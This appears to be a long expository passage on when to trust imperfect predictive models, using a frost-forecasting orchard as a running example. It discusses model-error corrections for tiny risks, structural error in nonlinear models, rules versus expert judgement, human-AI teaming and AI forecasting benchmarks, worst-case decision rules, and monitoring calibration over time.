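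The disagreement about the X-ray model is sharpest when the model is accurate. Suppose the hospital X-rays its Covid patients in bed and everyone else standing up, so that the space above the shoulders does correlate with infection there, and the model is right 95 percent of the time. A process reliabilist can accept its diagnoses. Vandenburgh can't, because the model would also diagnose Covid in a patient who was in bed with a broken hip. The hospital has a practical reason to side with him, since anyone who changed how patients were positioned would break the model without knowing it.

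The hospital's own evidence was also weaker than its test results suggested. The hospital knew that the images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, so the model could have been treating any difference between the collections as a sign of disease. Testing it on images from the same two collections couldn't rule that out. Relying on the model was therefore unwarranted even before anybody discovered what it was using.

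The accounts differ over what to do when the grower doesn't know whether the network is calibrated in the valley. If it happens to be calibrated there, a process reliabilist can say that her beliefs are already justified. That doesn't help her decide whether to rely on it, because her evidence would be the same if it were badly calibrated. The other accounts are more useful to her because they describe what would count as finding out whether the network is reliable.

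If she already heats every night, she can continue for one spring while she records the network's forecasts and whether frost followed. Heating doesn't affect the frost, so she can test the network fairly without risking any fruit. If the network turns out to be as good as the orchard model, the test will have cost her the 40,000 she could have saved over 100 nights by relying on it from the start.

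## Small probabilities, high stakes and the chance that the model is wrong

The grower can test the valley network in one spring because frost is common. Other forecasts can't be tested this way because the events they concern are too rare and destructive. Suppose a safety report gives a one-in-a-billion probability that a physics experiment will destroy the Earth. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that readers shouldn't simply adopt that figure, because it is the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may be flawed.

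### The model-error formula

If *X* is the disaster, its total probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | sound) × P(sound) + P(*X* | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of disaster. Then

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

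Nearly all of this total comes from the second term, so a smaller figure in the report would barely change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. Even with a figure that small, the total would still be one in a million if the chances of a flaw and its consequences were the same as before.

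The correction hardly matters for ordinary forecasts. If the grower's model gives a 0.1 chance of frost, and there is one chance in a thousand that the model is flawed in a way that makes frost certain, the overall chance of frost rises only to 0.1009. The correction raises tiny estimates because almost any other value would be higher. By the same reasoning, it lowers estimates very close to 1.

### Why ordinary nights can't check a tiny figure

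Under the rule of three, supporting a risk estimate of one in a billion per night would take about three billion nights without a disaster. A good record on common events can't replace that evidence, because two models can give similar probabilities for common events and very different ones for rare events.

Suppose the trees themselves will die if the temperature falls 3.9 °C below the prediction. That is six times the typical error of 0.65 °C in the FAO's sample data. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of the temperature falling that far below the prediction is about one in a billion. Now suppose that on one night in a hundred, because of something not included in the model, the typical error is three times as large.

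| Temperature below the prediction by more than | Bell curve | With larger errors on one night in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 °C | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| 1.95 °C | 1 in 740 | 1 in 340 |
| 3.9 °C | 1 in a billion | 1 in 4,400 |

A record of 200 nights is too short to distinguish these two cases, because in either case it will probably contain no error in the second row. Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk estimate on the smaller, more common disasters that the same model predicts. Here, that would mean counting errors above 1.95 °C. In 10,000 independent nights there should be about 13 if the bell curve is right and about 29 if it isn't, so the test could reveal this fault. But a model that passed could still be wrong about the risk to the trees. If the larger errors came on only one night in 100,000, the count would hardly change, but the risk to the trees would be more than 200 times the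 stated figure.

### How often are arguments flawed?

The formula replaces one doubtful number with three, and the two new ones are harder to estimate. To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues start with retractions of scientific papers. A study of biomedical journals found that about 6 papers in 100,000 had been retracted, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since journals retract a paper only if somebody notices the problem.

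They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail. Its background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The theory may be fine but the model too narrow. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

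Such mistakes are more likely in long arguments. A safety analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of one kind of disaster was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

But most errors are harmless, including one in the Brookhaven case. Part of the argument for safety was that natural collisions in space hadn't destroyed the Earth. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because only people on surviving planets are around to notice. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, a lower limit than the earlier one.

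The chance that the model is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is flawed have to refer to the same flaws. If "flawed" covers every mistake that might lead to a retraction, the chance of a flaw may be one in a hundred, but the chance of disaster given such a flaw is small. If it covers only mistakes that hide a real danger, the chance of disaster is higher, but such mistakes are much rarer. Combining a retraction rate with the chance of disaster from the worst imaginable mistake would exaggerate the risk.

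### The risk if the argument fails

If the argument fails, the user is left with whatever else she knows about the danger. For frost that might be a century of climate records, but for a new kind of experiment it may be almost nothing. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, an online post, warns that not knowing a probability doesn't limit what it could be. The probability of harm if the argument fails might be one in a hundred, one in 10,000 or one in a million, and any error in guessing it carries through to the final answer. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, those three values give total probabilities of about one in 100,000, one in ten million and one in 500 million.

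Ord and colleagues admit that P(*X* | flawed), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is the hardest number to estimate, so for the Large Hadron Collider they asked how small it would need to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, P(*X* | flawed) × P(flawed) must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, P(*X* | flawed) would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it bold to assume this without a substantive argument. Their calculation shows that the safety report hadn't ruled out disaster to that standard, not that the collider was dangerous.

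"Probing the Improbable" cites a study by Giddings and Mangano as a good example of how to limit such a risk more effectively. The study gave three arguments that black holes from the collider would be harmless. First, such black holes should evaporate. Second, if they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and natural ones would already have shown whether they were dangerous. Third, if both expectations were wrong, such black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a one in a hundred chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The failures may not be fully independent, though, because the arguments come from the same paper and share some physics.

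The collider has since run for years without harm. We should expect this whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion, so we can't use it to judge which figure was better.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, made a similar point on the forum LessWrong. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. That figure is the confidence inside the argument, while the confidence outside it also allows for the model being wrong. If there were one chance in a thousand that the model was worthless, and a worthless model left the election a coin toss, the incumbent would have about one chance in 2,000 of losing. Elections are common enough that a reader could improve on the coin toss by checking how often incumbents win, but nobody could do the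 same for the collider.

The chance that the model is worthless still depends on which other models or arguments count as similar. In the forum discussion, a commenter on *I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty* suggests that he or she may disagree with another person about how confident to be because they choose different reference classes. The commenter expects more of today's physical theories to be wrong than the other person does, and proposes that they both answer many factual questions, such as whether Canada is larger than the Mediterranean, rate their confidence in each answer, and compare scores. This could show whether either of them is overconfident in general. But a person would need about 3,000 answers without a mistake to support an error rate of one in a thousand, and skill at geography questions may not carry over to physics.

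The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument, which may be flawed too. They accept this and suppose a 90 percent chance that readers should take safety reports at face value after all. The estimate for the first example would then be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. But the calculation keeps the one-in-a-million estimate for the other 10 percent, so the doubt about where that estimate came from remains.

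### A casino with a slightly wrong model

Some models are wrong even though nobody has made a slip. A model has structural error if its equations differ in form from those that govern the real system, so that no choice of constants would make it right. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) simulates what can happen to someone who relies on such a model.

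They imagined a pond in which *r* is the number of fish as a share of the most it can hold. The model predicts next week's value as

4*r*(1 − *r*),

while the real value is

0.9 × 4*r*(1 − *r*) + 0.1 × (16/5)(*r* − 2*r*³ + *r*⁴).

If the two start from the same *r*, they differ by at most 0.005 after one week. But small differences roughly double each week on average in this model, so a difference of 0.005 can grow to about 0.04 by week four and 0.6 by week eight.

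To allow for measurement error, Frigg and colleagues made probability forecasts as weather forecasters do, by running each equation from 1,024 slightly different starting values. In their main example, the two equations' forecasts were similar after four weeks and had almost no overlap after eight. Across 2,048 different starting forecasts, the model's eight-week forecast agreed with the correct one in only about a quarter of cases and was seriously misleading in almost half.

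They then imagined that the model's owner opens a casino and takes bets on the value of *r* four weeks ahead, when the model still looks good. The possible values are divided into 32 intervals. For each pound bet on the right interval, the casino pays £1 divided by the model's probability for that interval. Nine bettors start with £1,000 each, and in every round each bets a tenth of his money on intervals whose model probability falls within his own range, such as 1/16 to 1/8 or 1/8 to 1/4. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money and two were broke. In 2,048 further simulations with a casino that started with £1 million, most casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds and none lasted more than 40.

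The casino lost to bettors who knew no more than it did, because errors in small probabilities don't cancel out. Suppose the model gives two intervals probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05 when the true values are the other way round. A winning £1 bet on the first interval pays £100, and such bets win 5 percent of the time, so the casino loses an average of £4 on each. A winning £1 bet on the second pays £20, and such bets win 1 percent of the time, so the casino gains an average of only 80p on each.

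Frigg and colleagues tried limiting the payouts by raising every probability below a floor to that floor. Two bettors still made money with a floor of 0.05, only one did with 0.1, and none did with 0.2. But a grower with an action threshold of 0.03 who applied a floor of 0.05 to every forecast would heat every night, so the model would be useless to her. Averaging many models is another possible remedy, but Frigg and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the possible models or say how much weight each deserves.

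### Which forecasts does this threaten?

Frigg and colleagues concluded that people who make predictions with nonlinear models (those in which effects aren't proportional to causes) should have to show that small errors in the equations won't ruin their forecasts. Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) replied in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* that this argument extends a result about the pond to climate models by analogy. They said most of its claims are overstated because many climate projections differ from the pond in important ways.

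A system is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equations leaves its overall pattern of behaviour intact. Frigg and colleagues pointed out that many systems lack this property. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) reply that a single exception among the nearby models is enough for a system to lack it, and that this exception needn't produce large errors. They note that the solar system lacks it too, yet astronomers predict the planets very well.

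Nabergall and colleagues also object to calling the two pond equations close. By the one-week measure, adding any formula to the model counts as a small change if the formula's weight is low enough. Some of the resulting models will soon go badly wrong and others will stay accurate indefinitely, so one example can't show how often scientists' actual mistakes are harmful. They say small changes to weather and climate models usually make little difference, but they accept that there are exceptions, such as Hurricane Sandy in 2012. A week or more before it struck, the European Centre's forecasts correctly predicted that it would head towards New York while an American model predicted that it would head out to sea, and the difference between the models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting conditions. They conclude that people have to look at the evidence for each model.

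Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail. They claim that if a model is structurally unstable, structural error limits its ability to give probabilities fit for decisions. This is more cautious than the 2014 article, which said that the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model. The newer claim still leaves open how large the errors will be in a particular case. The 2014 article offered only plausibility arguments, not a proof, that forecasts from such models drift apart.

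The simulation shows that a model can be very close to the truth for one step and ruinous after four, but Nabergall and colleagues seem right that it can't show how common this is. The problem is most serious for precise probabilities about a particular time so far ahead that nobody has a record of similar forecasts. Frigg and colleagues give the example of a British project that forecast the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. They don't think the problem casts doubt on global warming itself, which basic physics and observations support. The problem hardly affects tonight's frost forecast, because the grower can check hundreds of forecasts made the same way.

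### When to replace a tiny probability

A user should replace a model's stated probability with a larger one when she has evidence about both the chance that the model is flawed and the risk if it is. Suppose records from other orchards suggest one chance in ten that the larger temperature errors occur. The nightly risk to the trees is then about one in 44,000. If losing them would cost 500,000, protection is worth up to about 11 a night, compared with almost nothing at a risk of one in a billion. The new figure is only an estimate, but Thompson and Smith argue that decisions are more robust when people base them on their best estimate of the real world than on a figure that is optimal only inside a model.

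If the risk given a flaw is a guess, it is more honest to state the total risk as a range than as a single number. In the earlier example, the total ran from one in 500 million to one in 100,000. Across that whole range, protection is worth buying if it costs a billionth of the possible loss, but not if it costs a thousandth. At prices in between, the range may not settle the decision, and choosing a number from the middle would hide that uncertainty.

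In that case it makes sense to look for a precaution that works whatever the probability is. The grower could plant some of her trees on another slope, so that one cold night can't kill them all. The casino could cap its total payout. The planners of an experiment that can wait could have one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that there is a danger, and let each criticise the other's work, as Ord and colleagues advise for reducing unconscious bias. These measures cost money too, and a grower might reasonably decide that the second slope is too expensive.

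A common objection to taking small risks seriously is that anyone could then block anything by claiming it might destroy the world, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for heeding warnings about AI, replies that the probabilities claimed in those warnings are far from tiny. It adds that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on, and that people often have to use rough expert judgements when doing nothing is also a choice. For risks that really are tiny, Ord and colleagues consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody knows of any way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. But physicists could describe how the collider might cause a disaster, and not switching it on carried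 no matching danger.

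## Deciding how far to rely on an imperfect model

Every frost model is wrong somewhere, but the grower still has to decide each night whether to heat. Whether she should rely on the model depends on how the cost of following it compares with the cost of what she would do without it. Suppose frost occurs on 15 percent of the nights when the model forecasts a 0.1 probability of frost. The model is then badly calibrated, but following it for 100 nights costs 80,000, which is 20,000 less than heating every night. The saving would disappear only if frost occurred on 20 percent of those nights.

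The best available model can also be worse than using no model. Once the neighbour's wall traps cold air in the orchard, for example, following the model costs 40,000 more than heating every night, even if every other model on sale is worse. *Take models off the table*, a research summary from the London School of Economics, recommends comparing complex models with much simpler statistics and discarding any complex model that adds no useful information.

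### Statistical rules and expert judgement

Without a model, people often turn to an expert. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which experts and statistical rules made predictions from the same evidence. The experts weighed the evidence informally, while a rule might add up test scores with fixed weights. Meehl concluded that the rules were at least as reliable as the experts. Bishop and Trout (2002) report in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* that almost every clear-cut study since then has supported his conclusion, on subjects from criminal reoffending to brain damage. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reached the same conclusion from 136 studies.

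The average advantage of rules over experts is modest, though. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of health and behaviour and found that rules were about 10 percent more accurate. The rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half the expert was roughly as good or better. When the two are equally accurate, the rule is still the better choice if it costs less.

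A rule doesn't need precise weights to predict well. Bishop and Trout explain that in predictions about people, the best clues tend to be fairly informative and to overlap, so changing their weights makes little difference. Even giving every clue equal weight works reasonably well. Extra evidence can make experts less accurate. People who select employees or students predict less accurately after holding unstructured interviews than they would have without them.

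These comparisons gave both sides the same evidence, whereas a grower with a hygrometer has evidence that her model doesn't use. Bishop and Trout reply that people can usually turn such observations into numbers and add them to the rule. For example, a rule that predicts whether electroshock therapy will work includes the clinician's rating of how well patients understand their condition. The grower might do better to add humidity to the model than to adjust its forecasts by feel.

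### When to overrule the model

Meehl's "broken leg" case is the standard argument for sometimes ignoring a formula. Suppose a formula accurately predicts how often a man goes to the cinema each week. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. A broken leg is easy to verify and obviously keeps people at home, but it is so rare that the formula's data would hardly reflect it.

Experts tend to overestimate how often a case is a "broken leg", an exception that justifies overriding a rule. Bishop and Trout cite studies from 1966, 1968 and 1984 in which experts saw a rule's predictions and could override them. They did so too often, and their final predictions were less reliable than the rule's.

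The orchard costs show how this can happen. If the grower heats despite a forecast of 0.1, she spends 1,000 on fuel and saves 5,000 if frost comes, so her overrides pay only if frost comes on more than one in five of those nights. Suppose she does this on ten nights when a neighbour further up the valley has already reported ice, and frost comes on four of them. She spends 10,000 and saves 20,000. Encouraged, she also heats on 20 nights when the sky looks wrong to her, and frost comes on one. This costs 20,000 and saves 5,000, so her 30 overrides lose 5,000 in total.

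She can find out whether her overrides help by writing down each one, with the reason, before she knows the outcome. Ten overrides are too few to prove much. If the true chance of frost on such nights were 20 percent, so that overriding only broke even, she would still see frost on four or more of the ten nights about 12 percent of the time.

Bishop and Trout advise overriding a rule only in very unusual circumstances, such as when researchers have found a variable that would improve it. That seems a sensible default when the rule is better than the expert, but more recent experiments suggest it is too strict when the expert is better.

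### People and AI systems together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People working with an AI system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

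The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the studies in the review used the same design for several tasks, with these accuracies:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
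| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would fit the older studies of overrides, in which the experts were usually no better than the rule to begin with.

Most of those systems did not use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. A manager who reads an experiment without that test can learn whether the AI helped the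 staff, but not whether the AI would have done at least as well without them.

Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other differences between the experiments might explain this. Another limitation is that AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, the two reviews share almost no studies, so their agreement makes the overall pattern more credible. Part of the shortfall may be a version of the optimizer's curse, since the combinations are compared with the better of two noisy scores.

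The grower could divide the work by following the model on ordinary nights and deciding for herself only on kinds of night she has named in advance. She would then have less opportunity to find exceptions that the model doesn't account for.

### AI forecasters and human experts

On questions about politics, economics and world events, the alternative to an AI forecaster is usually a person, and the gap between them has narrowed quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best AI model on ForecastBench, the live test mentioned earlier, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*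 reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters in the test worked largely alone. They also made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it says this estimate grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment also points to an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the testers gave it. An AI that copies a good market will be accurate, but it won't help a user who can look up the price.

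Tests in which people and AI systems forecast at the same time avoid the problem of old human forecasts. In one such test by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, a team of ten professional forecasters competed with a team of the ten best bots (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Scores varied so much between questions that the 0.26-point gap could easily be due to chance, but this variation also means the test can't show that the two teams are equally good.

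The choice of bot still matters a lot. A team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, in September 2026. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes results in such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

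Most of these questions are about what will happen, not what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts in the field thought the AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters. A finance ministry that can't wait weeks for a team of superforecasters could therefore reasonably ask a leading AI forecaster how likely an interest-rate cut is next month. It has less reason to rely on the same system to predict what a tax cut would do to unemployment.

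### Planning for the worst case

Sometimes a user knows that a model is right on average but not whether each forecast value is right. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* proposes a cautious rule for this situation. Let *q*(*v*) be the real frequency of frost after a forecast of *v*, and let *Q* contain every possible *q* that fits what the grower has established about the model. For each policy, she works out the average payoff in the worst of those cases, and she picks the policy for which it is highest:

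maximise over policies *a*: min over *q* in *Q* of E[*u*(*a*(*p*), *q*(*p*))].

Here *p* is the forecast and *u*(*a*, *q*) is the expected payoff of action *a* when frost has probability *q*. If she has established full calibration, the only possibility is *q*(*v*) = *v*, and the rule is the ordinary best response. If she has established nothing, frost might come every night, so she heats every night.

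In an intermediate case, a model forecasts frost with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5 on ten nights each, for a total of ten expected frosts over 40 nights. The grower has established only that this total is right, so she doesn't know how many frosts follow each forecast.

| Policy for the 40 nights | Cost if every forecast is right | Worst cost with ten frosts |
|---|---|---|
| Heat when the forecast is above 0.2 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
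| Heat every night | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Never heat | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The best response could cost 70,000 because all ten frosts might come on the 20 nights with low forecasts. Under the cautious rule, she heats every night, even when the forecast is 0.05, in effect replacing each forecast with the average of 0.25. If the average had been below 0.2, she would never have heated under the same rule, even after a forecast of 0.5. So the rule limits her average cost over many nights but may leave the crop unprotected on a given night.

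She can do better by establishing slightly more. A model is decision calibrated if, among the nights on which each action is the best response, the forecasts add up to the actual number of frosts in the long run:

E[(*Y* − *p*(*X*)) × 1{*a* is the best response to *p*(*X*)}] = 0 for every action *a*,

where 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The grower has two actions, so she needs only two checks. The forecasts below 0.2 should lead to two frosts, and those above 0.2 to eight.

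If both totals are right, the cautious rule and the best response are the same. The best response costs 30,000 in every case that fits the totals, because its cost depends only on the number of frosts on unheated nights. In one of those cases every forecast is exactly right, and then no other policy costs less than 30,000. Every other policy therefore has a worst-case cost of at least 30,000.

Even so, the best response may not actually be the cheapest policy. If all eight frosts on the high side follow forecasts of 0.5 and none follow forecasts of 0.3, leaving the heaters off at 0.3 would save 10,000, but if the forecasts are exactly right, it would cost an extra 5,000. She can't tell from the two totals which is true.

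The study tested a version of the cautious rule on two sets of data. The user chose how many staff a bicycle-hire scheme needed, given a forecast of rider numbers, and how much to invest, given a forecast of house values. The user assumed only that the model's errors were unrelated to the size of its forecasts, which a common training method tends to produce. The table gives average payoffs on new data and on outcomes altered to lower the best response's payoff as much as that assumption allows.

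| | New data, best response | New data, cautious rule | Altered data, best response | Altered data, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Houses | 0.216 | 0.207 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The cautious rule lowered the payoff by about 2 percent for bicycles and 4 percent for houses when conditions stayed the same, and raised it by about 5 and 7 percent on the altered data. If these were the only two possibilities, the rule would raise the average payoff only if the altered conditions had at least a 37 percent chance for bicycles, or 45 percent for houses. Those are high probabilities for a worst case that the researchers constructed on purpose. Worst-case planning makes more sense for a user who has no idea how likely the bad cases are, or who couldn't survive one.

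The guarantee also covers only changes that don't alter the established totals. The neighbour's wall would increase the number of frosts, and neither check on past nights could show that.

### Limiting the damage

If the grower already heats every night, she can also keep doing so for a spring while she tests the model, as the grower in the valley did. This protects her against a model that was never suited to her orchard, but not against later changes in conditions. A hospital can't learn how its doctors will respond to the forecasts if it hides them during such a test.

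She can cap the loss from any one decision. Suppose fuel costs and frost losses are proportional to area, and she heats half of the orchard every night and follows the model for the rest. If the model is calibrated, this costs 80,000 per 100 nights, compared with 60,000 for following the model across the whole orchard, but no single mistake can cost more than 2,500. The cap limits the damage from a rare, disastrous error, which no record could rule out, but it helps less with a steady run of ordinary errors. If frost followed 30 percent of the forecasts of 0.1, she would spend 120,000, which is more than the 100,000 it costs to heat the whole orchard every night.

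Another control is to abstain, which means ignoring the forecast and heating when the evening's readings are unlike those in the model's data. This helps with problems like FourCastNet's with storms stronger than any it had learned from. It can't help with the neighbour's wall, because the evening readings look the same as before. Abstaining when a forecast of 0.1 would have been right wastes an average of 500 a night, so the grower shouldn't do it too readily. If the model uses ten independent readings and she abstains whenever any of them is outside the middle 98 percent of its past values, she will abstain on about 18 percent of ordinary nights.

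### How long monitoring takes

If the relation between the readings and frost changes, the grower can detect it only from outcomes, so she has to keep checking the model's record while she uses it. She should decide in advance what would make her stop relying on it. Otherwise she may explain away each missed frost as bad luck, or panic after two in a row.

The rule also has to account for repeated checks. The earlier test on 20 forecasts of 0.1 had about a 4 percent chance of rejecting a calibrated model, but if she applied it to four batches of 20, the chance of rejecting the model at least once would rise to about 16 percent.

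A running score avoids this. She starts each spring with a score of 1 and updates it after every forecast of 0.1, multiplying by 0.3/0.1 = 3 if frost comes and by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 if it doesn't. The score measures how much better a frost rate of 30 percent explains the record than a rate of 10 percent does. She stops using the model if the score reaches 20, which happens if she sees three frosts within the first 4 nights with 0.1 forecasts, four within 9, five within 14, six within 20 or seven within 25. If the true rate is 10 percent and the nights are independent, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

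Suppose somebody built the wall over the winter, and "10 percent" nights are now "30 percent" nights.

| Nights with a forecast of 0.1 | Chance that she has noticed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 62% |
| 30 | 78% |
| 40 | 87% |

On average she notices after about 22 such nights, or about four weeks, since the model forecasts 0.1 on four nights in five. Each of those nights costs her an average of 500 more than heating would have, so the delay costs about 11,000. If the change comes in the middle of the season, the delay is longer, because a run of good nights has lowered the score. After 20 nights with two frosts, the score is about 0.1, and she would need about 15 more nights to notice. Frosts also cluster in cold spells, so false alarms are more common than one in 20.

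Small changes take a long time to show up in the score. If the frost rate rose to 25 percent, she would need about 40 nights to notice, and if it rose to 15 percent, she might never notice. That is acceptable because, at 15 percent, following the model still costs less than heating every night.

Rare events are a bigger problem. If frost began to occur on 3% of the nights with a forecast of 0.01, a similar score would take more than 225 such nights on average to reach 20. A grower with a threshold of 0.02 could spend several springs leaving her heaters off on nights when she should light them. She would probably lose several crops before the score reached 20, so she would have to limit those losses in some other way, such as by always heating part of the orchard.
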